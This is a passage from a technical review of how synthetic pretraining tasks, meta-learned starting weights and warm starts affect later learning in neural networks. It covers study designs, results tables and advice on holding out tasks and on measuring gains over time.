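| HotpotQA | 41.34 | 43.54 | 2.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 50.37 | 51.24 | 0.9 |

The larger model also gained on the first two collections, even though its loss on web text was slightly worse than the baseline's. It didn't gain on the third. The researchers pretrained this model only once, so its results are less certain.

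In all three collections, the stack-trained models did better on every type of question that relies mainly on a chain of steps, each using the previous answer. They showed no consistent gain on questions that compare or merge separate facts. This pattern is better evidence of a specific skill than the average gain is, because a generally better starting point should help with both types.

The largest gain was on MuSiQue, where the researchers supplied only the relevant passages. The other two collections also included irrelevant ones, so the stack task may help a model follow a chain of facts more than it helps the model find those facts.

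A small change to the synthetic task removed the benefit. Shinnick and colleagues kept the same input sequences but replaced the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest symbol first instead of the newest. Models trained on the queue task had a similar loss on web text but answered the questions worse than models that started from random weights.

One plausible reason is that the queue task is easier than it looks. Suppose a program adds 1, adds 2, removes a symbol and adds 3. The stack now holds 1 and 3, and the queue holds 2 and 3. A queue always holds the most recently added symbols, so a network only has to count how many remain and copy that many from the end. A stack can hold symbols from anywhere in the sequence, so the network has to work out which removal cancelled which addition.

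In another variant, the program kept the stack but listed its final contents in random order. This version retained most of the benefit on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but did somewhat worse on MuSiQue. The benefit therefore seems to depend more on tracking what is left on the stack than on listing it in order.

Shinnick and colleagues also compared 12 kinds of synthetic data on their link-following task, and models pretrained on the stack learned it fastest. That task is itself a chain, so the ranking is weak evidence about other targets. On the recall task of Jiang and colleagues, for example, a model pretrained on balanced brackets did much better than one pretrained on the stack.

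### Grammar or looking things up?

Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of brackets to their similarity to grammar. In "the keys that the man lost are here", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", even though another clause separates them. Brackets nest in much the same way, so a network that has learned to match them might learn sentence structure more easily. Hu and colleagues reported that their pretrained models did better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences. The models also did better on verbatim retrieval, a test in which a list of nouns appears twice in a passage and the model can use the first list to predict the second.

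Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated both tests on their 12 combinations of model size and text mixture. They called a gain stable if its average over the last six checkpoints was larger than its standard deviation across them.

| Measure | Combinations that improved | Stable gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 11 of 12 | 10 |
| Verbatim retrieval | 12 of 12 | 7 |
| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 |

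BLiMP scores fluctuated so much during training that in half of the combinations the sign of the effect depended on whether the researchers used the final checkpoint or the average. Verb agreement and sentence structure, the parts of BLiMP closest to bracket matching, showed no stable overall gain either. The only stable gain on BLiMP was 4.1 points, for a one-billion-weight model trained on the OLMo3 mixture, but the same model lost half a point on the ten benchmarks.

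Retrieval fits the results better, although the evidence for it has weaknesses too. The retrieval score is the average loss over the whole passage, so a model can improve it by predicting the surrounding words better, without recalling the list any better. On OLMo3 at 3 billion weights, a first phase of ordinary text lowered this loss by 0.115, more than brackets did in any of the 12 combinations, but raised the benchmark average by only about 0.3 points. Improving on this test is therefore not enough to produce a large gain elsewhere.

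A comparison of generators gives a stronger argument against grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues trained 3-billion-weight models after four kinds of first phase and averaged the changes over the four text mixtures:

| First phase | Ten benchmarks (points) | BLiMP (points) | Retrieval loss (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers that identify each pair | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
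| Cellular automata | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Set (removing duplicates) | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Pretraining on cellular automata helped about as much as pretraining on brackets, even though cellular automata contain no nested structure. To predict the next grid, a model has to look back at the same place in the previous grid, just as it has to look back at the opening bracket to predict a closing one.

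Pretraining on Set hurt performance on all four groups of benchmarks, a clear case of negative transfer. The largest fall, 11.2 points, was on LAMBADA, which forms a group by itself and had gained the most from brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that Set teaches no retrieval, because a model only has to record which symbols it has seen. But the model also has to list the symbols in their original order, and one natural way to do this is to find its place in the input and move on to the next new symbol, which requires retrieving an earlier position. Attention layers pretrained on Set greatly improved recall in Jiang and colleagues' small networks, so Set can teach a network to look things up.

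The two teams' use of Set also differed in more than the length of training. Jiang and colleagues used short sequences and counted the loss only on the answer, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 integers and counted the loss on every token. If the latter's program draws each integer at random from the 999 values, about 1,300 of the 2,048 are unpredictable, and most of the training teaches the model that context doesn't help prediction. That can't be the whole explanation, because opening brackets are random too and brackets still helped. The much longer training remains the more likely cause. Jiang and colleagues also judged success by perplexity on text, not by benchmarks, so the two results may not contradict each other.

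### Starting weights chosen for fast learning

Meta-training adjusts a network's starting weights so that it learns new tasks quickly. It should therefore be a good way to build in a bias that helps on tasks beyond the practice tasks. Bencomo and colleagues used it to compare the influence of starting weights and architecture. They meta-trained 430 networks of four designs: feedforward networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that update a memory at every step.

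In one task, a network saw five objects, each labelled by whether it fit a hidden concept such as "blue and large", and had to classify others. Networks trained for 200 steps from random weights scored between 63.5% and 73.4%, depending on their design and on whether the objects were pictures or strings of bits. Meta-trained networks scored between 82.3% and 85.8% after a single step, so the choice of design mattered much less once the starting weights were good. The test concepts were new, but they came from the same source as the practice ones.

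Bencomo and colleagues used remainders to test networks on tasks further from those they had practised on. Dividing 23 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and 7 is called the modulus. Each network was given 20 noisy examples for one unknown modulus and had to predict the remainders for other numbers below 100. In one version, the researchers meta-trained networks on odd moduli and tested them on even ones up to 40. In the other, they meta-trained on moduli from 1 to 20 and tested on 21 to 40. The table gives the mean squared error for networks that received the numbers as pictures. The meta-trained networks took one training step on the examples, while the others started from random weights and took ten.

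| Network | Even moduli: meta-trained | Even moduli: random start | Moduli 21–40: meta-trained | Moduli 21–40: random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedforward | 1.0 | 35.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 |
| Convolutional | 1.2 | 35.4 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| LSTM | 0.9 | 12.6 | 89.4 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | 2.5 | 8.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |

Meta-training helped greatly on the even moduli, each of which lies next to odd moduli used in practice. On moduli above 20, it left every design worse off than a random start. Always answering with the average remainder would give an error of roughly 80 on these moduli, and the LSTM did worse than that. Bencomo and colleagues plotted one LSTM's predictions and found that it drew curves like those of the small moduli it had practised, although the examples clearly fit a larger one. With 100 examples, the meta-trained networks fell further behind for most designs, because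 they mostly couldn't use the extra data and the random starts could.

Architecture mattered again in a test on handwriting. Networks had to tell apart 20 characters from unfamiliar alphabets after seeing five examples of each. After meta-training on 30 alphabets, a convolutional network scored 94.9% and a transformer 89.6%. After meta-training on only ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still scored 89.8%, but the transformer fell to 55.4%. Neither network did worse after meta-training on only five European alphabets, so the drop didn't come simply from having fewer alphabets. The convolutional network's built-in restrictions seem to make up for part of what the networks couldn't learn from the ancient alphabets.

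McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-training to give a network a preference for simple rules. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible rules before it sees any data, and updates them as examples arrive. McCoy and Griffiths defined a prior that favours rules with short definitions and used it to generate thousands of formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on (written aⁿbⁿ). They then meta-trained an LSTM on these languages. On 56 test languages, the LSTM did about as well as a program that reasons explicitly with such a prior, and far better than an ordinary network. It also learned some aspects of English syntax better than a standard network did, even though English differs much more from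 the meta-training languages than the test languages do.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubted that the network had learned a preference for simplicity. If it had, meta-training on complicated languages should give worse results. They generated 5,000 languages and found that changing how often the network trained on simple or complicated ones made no difference to later learning. They then meta-trained on a single language, reassigning the symbols in every round so that the network couldn't memorise them. One well-chosen language, such as aⁿbⁿcⁿ, could help as much as all 5,000. Languages whose rules need no counting or other extra memory hardly helped.

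Goodale and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned a reusable mechanism, probably a counter. They support this by showing that meta-training didn't help GRUs, a simpler kind of recurrent network that can't keep an open-ended count. But they didn't look for a counter inside the network, and all their targets were small artificial languages. The LSTMs also never fully learned to repeat an arbitrary string, which takes more than counting. If they are right, the variety in a practice task matters less than whether the task forces the network to build a mechanism the target requires.

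*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tests how well one of McCoy and Griffiths' meta-trained networks counts, by training it on aⁿbⁿ and checking for which n it predicts the end of the string at the right moment.

| Training strings | Longest n in training | Correct up to n = |
| --- | --- | --- |
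| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

A learner that had found the rule would be right for every n. McCoy and Griffiths scored the network on the 25 most frequent strings, which are short, so their measure could not show this limit. Still, generalizing from strings of n = 4 to n = 51 with ten examples shows a strong and useful bias. The network did not improve with 10,000 times as much data, which suggests that it counts approximately and that further training doesn't fix this.

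Well and colleagues also found that the benefit depends on stopping early. McCoy and Griffiths trained on each small set of strings for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the loss on unseen strings rose while the training loss fell, most clearly for languages with a wide variety of strings. They argue that the method therefore doesn't give the network a prior, because a prior would keep constraining the learner however long it trained. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) had interpreted this kind of meta-training as estimating a prior, but Well and colleagues reply that the theoretical result holds only under assumptions that the LSTM doesn't meet. The dispute is partly about what counts as a prior. Starting weights that favour counting are an inductive bias under Mitchell's definition whether or not they amount to a prior,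 though further training can gradually remove that bias.

### From symbols to molecules, pictures and tables

Chemists often write a molecule as a string of characters. Acetic acid is CC(=O)O, where the parentheses mark a branch, and matching digits in other molecules mark the two atoms that close a ring. Nested brackets therefore look a little like branches, and crossing brackets look like rings. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* tests whether synthetic tasks like these help a transformer with 44 million weights. The researchers trained it on one of five tasks, then on 250,000 unlabelled molecules with some characters hidden, and finally on a small set of molecules with measured or calculated properties.

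The table shows the change in error compared with a model that skipped the synthetic phase, so negative numbers are improvements. Lipophilicity is how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, and the orbital gap is a difference between two electron energies. FreeSolv is a set of 642 molecules with their energies of dissolving in water.

| Synthetic task | Lipophilicity | Orbital gap (1,000 molecules) | FreeSolv |
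| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing a sequence | −4.8% | −1.9% | −2.6% |
| Crossing brackets | −3.5% | +0.7% | +12.4% |
| Shortest paths in molecule-like graphs | −1.7% | +0.3% | +3.1% |
| Nested brackets | −1.3% | −0.8% | +5.7% |
| Cellular automata | −0.3% | +1.5% | +11.2% |

Reversal helped most in the end, although it has the least obvious connection with chemistry. The tasks that resemble molecule strings gave the model an early advantage on the unlabelled molecules, but this faded within a few passes over them.

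A published version of the same model, pretrained on about 100 million molecules, had a 5.4% lower error on lipophilicity than the 250,000-molecule baseline. Training on the reversal task for 1,250 steps, using generated sequences, gave nearly the same improvement. But the published model was 12% worse than the baseline on FreeSolv, so differences of this size on a small dataset may mean little.

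The researchers chose the difficulty and length of each synthetic phase based on its results on lipophilicity. All five synthetic tasks then improved results on lipophilicity, two on the orbital gap, and one on FreeSolv. This calls for caution, because tuning to one target would produce the same pattern. Reversal improved all three, so it is the best candidate for real transfer, but its gain on lipophilicity is only about twice the standard error, and the researchers ran each synthetic phase once.

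Two further experiments left out the unlabelled molecules, so the synthetic phase was the only pretraining. In the first, the advantage of nested brackets in predicting the orbital gap grew steadily as the researchers cut the number of labelled molecules from 108,446 to 1,000, as one would expect of a useful bias. The second varied the length of the synthetic phase. With 128 types of nested bracket, 6,000 steps reduced the error on lipophilicity by 9.6% compared with random starting weights, but 24,000 steps increased it by 13.3%. Four of the five synthetic tasks went from helping to hurting as the model came close to solving them. When the researchers transferred only the attention layers, both kinds of brackets still helped at the longest lengths. The harm therefore came partly from the MLPs, which were also the likely obstacle when Jiang and colleagues pretrained on Set.

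The same paper cites *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (2026), in which Shinnick and others found that pretraining on formal languages can improve vision transformers. These networks process an image as a sequence of patches, so it is less surprising that pretraining on sequences of symbols could help. The paper also cites evidence that pretraining on music can benefit language models.

Training on synthetic data has been most successful for tables, but that training takes a lot of compute. TabPFN, a transformer that Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, trains only on millions of program-generated tables. It then takes a real table with some labels missing and predicts them from the labelled rows, without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better than earlier methods that have to be fitted to each table separately. Hollmann and colleagues made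 the synthetic tables varied enough to cover the kinds of relationship found in real ones, so the result is closer to the one for even moduli than to the one for moduli above 20.

### How to hold out a task

Held-out examples of a task show only whether a network has learned that task, so to show that a bias helps on other tasks, researchers have to hold out whole tasks and decide how those differ from the practice tasks. Bencomo and colleagues used the same networks and the same kind of problem in two splits, yet meta-training appeared to help greatly in one and do harm in the other. A study that reported only the results for even moduli would be accurate but very misleading. Researchers should choose a split that tests their claim. If they claim that a network has learned to count, the held-out strings should be far longer than any in practice, as in the test by Well and colleagues.

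Held-out tasks also must not be used for tuning. Suppose a team wants to know whether the stack task helps with chains of facts in general. It could gather six groups of target tasks, such as questions about films, family trees and computer code. It would choose the number of stack steps and the other settings using five groups, test on the sixth, and repeat until it had tested on each group once. Each of the six results would then come from settings chosen without using the test group. The molecule study could have done the same with its three properties.

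The team should also name in advance some tasks that it expects the bias not to help. Shinnick and colleagues' comparison questions work well for this, because a gain there would have suggested a generally better starting point instead of a skill with chains. The team should also give the baseline its own best number of training steps. On moduli above 20, for example, the meta-trained feedforward network had a lower error (62.3) than a randomly initialized network after one step (66.9), but a higher error than one after ten steps (60.1).

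No held-out task is entirely new to a language model, because web text contains examples of almost everything, including chains of facts. But the team can keep the task from influencing the synthetic phase. Both models then train on the same text, so any difference between them on the held-out task must come from the synthetic phase or from chance.

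## Does the bias survive later training, and does timing matter?

Text training often lasts a hundred times as long as the synthetic phase before it, and it changes every weight that phase set. Two 2026 studies led to opposite advice about when to use synthetic data. Stern and colleagues found that models start to lose what they learned from synthetic data as soon as text training begins, and the researchers suggest mixing that data into the whole run. Shinnick and colleagues found that a synthetic phase helped most at the beginning, and that its advantage lasted through billions of tokens of text.

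### Models forget the synthetic task

Researchers usually can't tell whether a model can still predict brackets after text training, because they replace the embedding table and output layer when they switch to text. Stern and colleagues avoided this problem by using one vocabulary for text, brackets and cellular automata. They trained with 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, three times the largest budget at which they had fully tuned their settings. Some models trained on brackets, automata or computer code for the first 5% of operations, then on web text. Others trained on the same data mixed in as 5% of every batch.

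When the special data came first, the loss on it fell during that phase and began to rise as soon as text training started. When the special data was mixed into every batch, the loss on it kept falling to the end of the run. The mixed runs also did slightly better than the others on web text, though the difference was not significant for every kind of data.

The comparison on web text is uneven because all three mixed runs used the settings chosen for code. The runs that began with brackets or automata had twice the peak learning rate on text, and the bracket model also had 21 layers, compared with 24 for the rest. Only the two code runs had matching settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence about forgetting but weak evidence about whether mixing helps with text.

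Part of the rise in loss may also occur because web text never contains the closing-bracket tokens, so text training lowers their probability. Suppose a model gives the correct closing bracket a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 1 bit. If text training reduces that probability by a factor of 1,000, the loss rises to about 11 bits, even if the attention layers still find the right opening bracket.

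Stern and colleagues considered this objection and pointed to code. Most code tokens also occur in web text, so their probabilities have no reason to collapse, yet the loss on code rose too. They conclude that training on text gradually overwrites what the model learned. This answers the objection for code, but the loss on code depends heavily on details such as keywords and typical phrasing. A model could lose those and still keep a general skill, such as looking back for an earlier item.

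### Moving the stack phase

Shinnick and colleagues measured how well the model answered questions that need several facts after fine-tuning, not what it remembered of the stack task. They trained a model with 135 million weights on a fixed 2.69 billion tokens of text, and inserted the stack phase after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the text. Text training paused during the stack phase and then resumed its own schedule.

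The phase at the start gave the largest average gain over three question collections. Phases in the middle gave smaller gains, and a phase at the end gave none. The phase at the end was tested with three learning rates. The table shows the change in F1 compared with a model trained only on text.

| Stack phase | Learning rate | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
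| Before text | 0.004 | +3.9 | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| After text | 0.004 | −14.5 | −16.3 | −5.4 |
| After text | 0.0013 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
| After text | 0.0004 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

Training on stack data with the recipe that helped a random network badly damaged a trained one. Lower learning rates did less damage, which is consistent with the late phase only disturbing what the model had learned from text. No text training followed to repair the damage, so the result doesn't show that a trained model can't learn the skill. A fairer test would mix the stack data with text during the late phase.

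The phases in the middle did have text after them, so their smaller gains are more informative. But the learning-rate schedule may matter as much as the position. By Shinnick and colleagues' formula, the learning rate on text has dropped to about a quarter of its peak by the 75% mark, so the remaining text can do less to build on the stack skill or undo any harm. Restarting the learning rate after each insertion would show how much of the timing effect comes from the schedule.

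The order of training had the same effect in a smaller experiment. Four-layer models trained on text and then on the stack task were worse at following chains of four links than models trained only on text. The same stack training made a network with random weights almost perfect at following these chains, so its effect depends on the starting weights.

Adding later phases didn't reliably help either. Shinnick and colleagues kept the initial phase and added three more, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through text training. Compared with the initial phase alone, scores rose on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA but fell on MuSiQue.

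To test how long the advantage lasted, they fine-tuned copies of the model saved at successive points in text training. The model that began with the stack did better at every point, up to the full 2.69 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. That is a normal amount for a model of this size, though far less than many released models get.

### Forgetting a task and losing a bias

These results are compatible if a model can forget the synthetic task but keep the bias it gained from it. In Lippl and Lindsey's diagonal network, resetting the second layer erases everything the network could do on the old task, but the first-layer weights still favour the old features when the network learns a new task.

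A model can also retain the task without gaining a useful bias. Stern and colleagues' mixed runs kept getting better at brackets but showed no clear benefit on text.

A third possibility is that the bias survives but stops mattering because the baseline learns the same thing from text. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) found a case of this. They pre-pretrained models on ordinary text, part-of-speech sequences or crossing brackets, then replaced the tokenizer, embedding table and output layer before the main training. Pre-pretraining on text gave by far the largest early advantage over random weights, which they traced to an induction circuit, the set of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern.

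After 30 million words of the main training, a random model given only this induction circuit had about 80% of the full gain. Replacing the circuit in the pre-pretrained model with new random weights removed almost all of the gain. A hand-built circuit with no information about any language recovered the whole gain. The advantage then faded as the baseline formed its own induction circuit.

This may explain why the studies differ on how long a gain lasts. Repeated patterns are very common in text, so any model soon learns to continue them, and a head start on that skill is short. Passages that require a model to follow a chain of facts are rarer, so a head start there could last much longer. If so, how long a gain lasts depends on how long a model takes to learn the same skill from text alone. Nobody has tested this explanation across several skills in one set of models.

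To separate these possibilities, researchers could train three models on the same text. One would get only the text, one would get a stack phase first, and one would get the same stack data spread through every batch. At several points in training, they would make two copies of each model and fine-tune one on chain questions, as Shinnick and colleagues did. In the other, they would freeze the body and train only a new embedding table and output layer on the stack task. If the body still holds the stack skill, this copy should learn the stack task sooner than the matching copy of the text-only model. Because the embedding table and output layer are new, the collapse of unused tokens could not hide the skill.

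If the advantage on chain questions lasted after the recovery test showed nothing left of the stack skill, the bias would not depend on remembering the task. If the advantage and the skill declined together, Stern and colleagues would be right to treat forgetting as a warning sign. If the model with mixed data remembered the stack best but answered no better than the model that practised it first, better retention would not be worth pursuing. Until someone runs this test, the loss on synthetic data is useful as a diagnostic but should not replace measuring the gain.

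### Formal derivations before 100 billion tokens

The longest test relative to model size is in *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026), which trained a model with 254 million weights on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, or roughly 400 tokens per weight. Yamaguchi and colleagues, whose bracket gains also lasted to 100 billion tokens, trained on 33 tokens per weight.

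Cheng and colleagues wrote down 247 rules of inference and generated proofs backwards. Given the goal "Q or P", the program can replace it with three premises, "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F", and then break those down. The model is given the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and predicts the next step. They compared about 2.5 billion tokens of these proofs with the same amount of bracket data or list operations, and tested each model on 17 skills, including word forms, reading comprehension and operations on strings.

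| First phase | Final perplexity | Average accuracy on 17 skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| List operations (Set, Sort, Union) | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Brackets, nested and crossing | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The perplexity gain of about 1%, only about 0.014 bits per token, appeared within the first billion tokens of text and was still there at the end. Derivations and brackets ended with the same perplexity but differed by 7.1 points on the skills, which supports Shinnick and colleagues' view that perplexity can miss a large difference in ability.

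The skill scores are tentative because each condition had only one full run. The comparison also includes only skills on which at least one model with a symbolic first phase reached 80%, so it would omit any skill that only the baseline learned. The main reported saving, 80% accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens than the baseline, is unreliable. The table gives the baseline's final accuracy as 77.3%, so the baseline either reached 80% and then declined or never reached it.

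The network's internals give better evidence of a lasting effect. At the end of training, the middle layers of the derivation model still behaved differently from the baseline's, and their activity was concentrated in fewer directions. The model also lost less accuracy when the researchers deleted weights. With 40% deleted, its average accuracy on the skills fell by 14.4% in relative terms, compared with 24.7% for the baseline. So the effect of the starting weights lasted through training on 100 billion tokens of text. Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether it also survives fine-tuning.

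### When a warm start does harm

The lasting effects of early training can also be harmful. Ash and Adams (*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, 2020) trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then on all of it. They trained another copy on the full collection from random weights. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but on new images the fresh network scored 56.2% and the warm-started one 51.7%. With the Adam optimizer, the scores were 78.0% and 74.4%. A few passes over the first half were enough to reduce accuracy on new images. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, was hardly affected.

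This result suggests that pretraining can do harm even when the first data come from exactly the same source as the second. Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reproduced the gap and found that neither wider and deeper networks nor a smooth transition between the two datasets removed it. They suspected that a pretrained network explores less when training resumes, and a learning rate ten times larger did shrink the gap substantially. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that restarting the learning rate nearly closed the gap.

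To remedy this, Ash and Adams multiplied every weight by a number below 1 and added a little random noise before the second round of training. In a simple three-layer network, a factor of 0.6 shrinks the outputs to 0.6³, or about a fifth, of their original size. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the network is less confident, so old examples produce a sizeable error signal again and new ones no longer dominate training. With this factor, their classifier did as well as one trained from scratch and trained much faster. Lippl and Lindsey's rescaling, which helped a network combine old features with new ones, is nearly the same operation.

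Ash and Adams also pretrained networks on one image collection and then trained them on another. Pretraining often helped when the second collection was small, but in many cases a freshly initialized network overtook the pretrained one as the second collection grew. The size at which this happened depended on the model and the data, and the researchers couldn't easily predict it.

Very long training can also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which wasn't in the rotation, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually got worse at learning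 Vietnamese, but the larger ones improved at first and began to decline later. An 83-million-weight model began to decline after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. Three small models also declined when all eight languages were mixed from the start, so the decline didn't require abrupt changes of language.

They fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. For a billion weights, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, although the largest model trained had less than a third as many weights. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found a related problem in existing language models, and its theory predicts the most harm when the early and later tasks are poorly matched.

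If the formula holds for synthetic data, a synthetic phase of a few million to a billion tokens is far too short to cause this kind of decline. The warm-start penalty is a more immediate concern because it can appear after a few passes over the data. It is most likely to matter when a model fits a limited dataset closely, as in fine-tuning, and less likely to matter during a single pass over web text.

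A gradual transition might reduce the harm. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks kept their ability to learn much longer when one task faded into the next than when it switched abruptly. Berariu and colleagues' smooth transition didn't help, but they studied one change between overlapping datasets, while Liu and Mou studied long series of different tasks. For language models, Liu and Mou's result suggests starting with mostly synthetic data and reducing its share step by step. This would keep the early exposure that Shinnick and colleagues found important and avoid the sudden switch that Stern and colleagues blame for forgetting.

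### When to measure a gain

Which first phase looks best can depend on when the models are tested. In Fittschen and colleagues' experiments, text was clearly the better first phase early in the main training, but by 300 million words the best model pre-pretrained on crossing brackets was ahead. Stopping at 30 million words would have led to the wrong choice for a longer run.

Researchers should therefore compare models at the amount of text they plan to use, and at some smaller amounts to see whether the gain is growing or fading. They should also track the baseline's skills, because the gap can shrink as the baseline catches up, even if the pretrained model has lost nothing.

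The final measurement should come after fine-tuning, because Shinnick and colleagues' gains did not show up in the loss on web text, and Ash and Adams's penalty did not show up in the training accuracy. It should also be repeated with fine-tuning sets of several sizes. Shinnick and colleagues used up to 20,000 questions from each collection, and a gain at that size could shrink or reverse at 200,000, as gains did for many of the image classifiers with more data.
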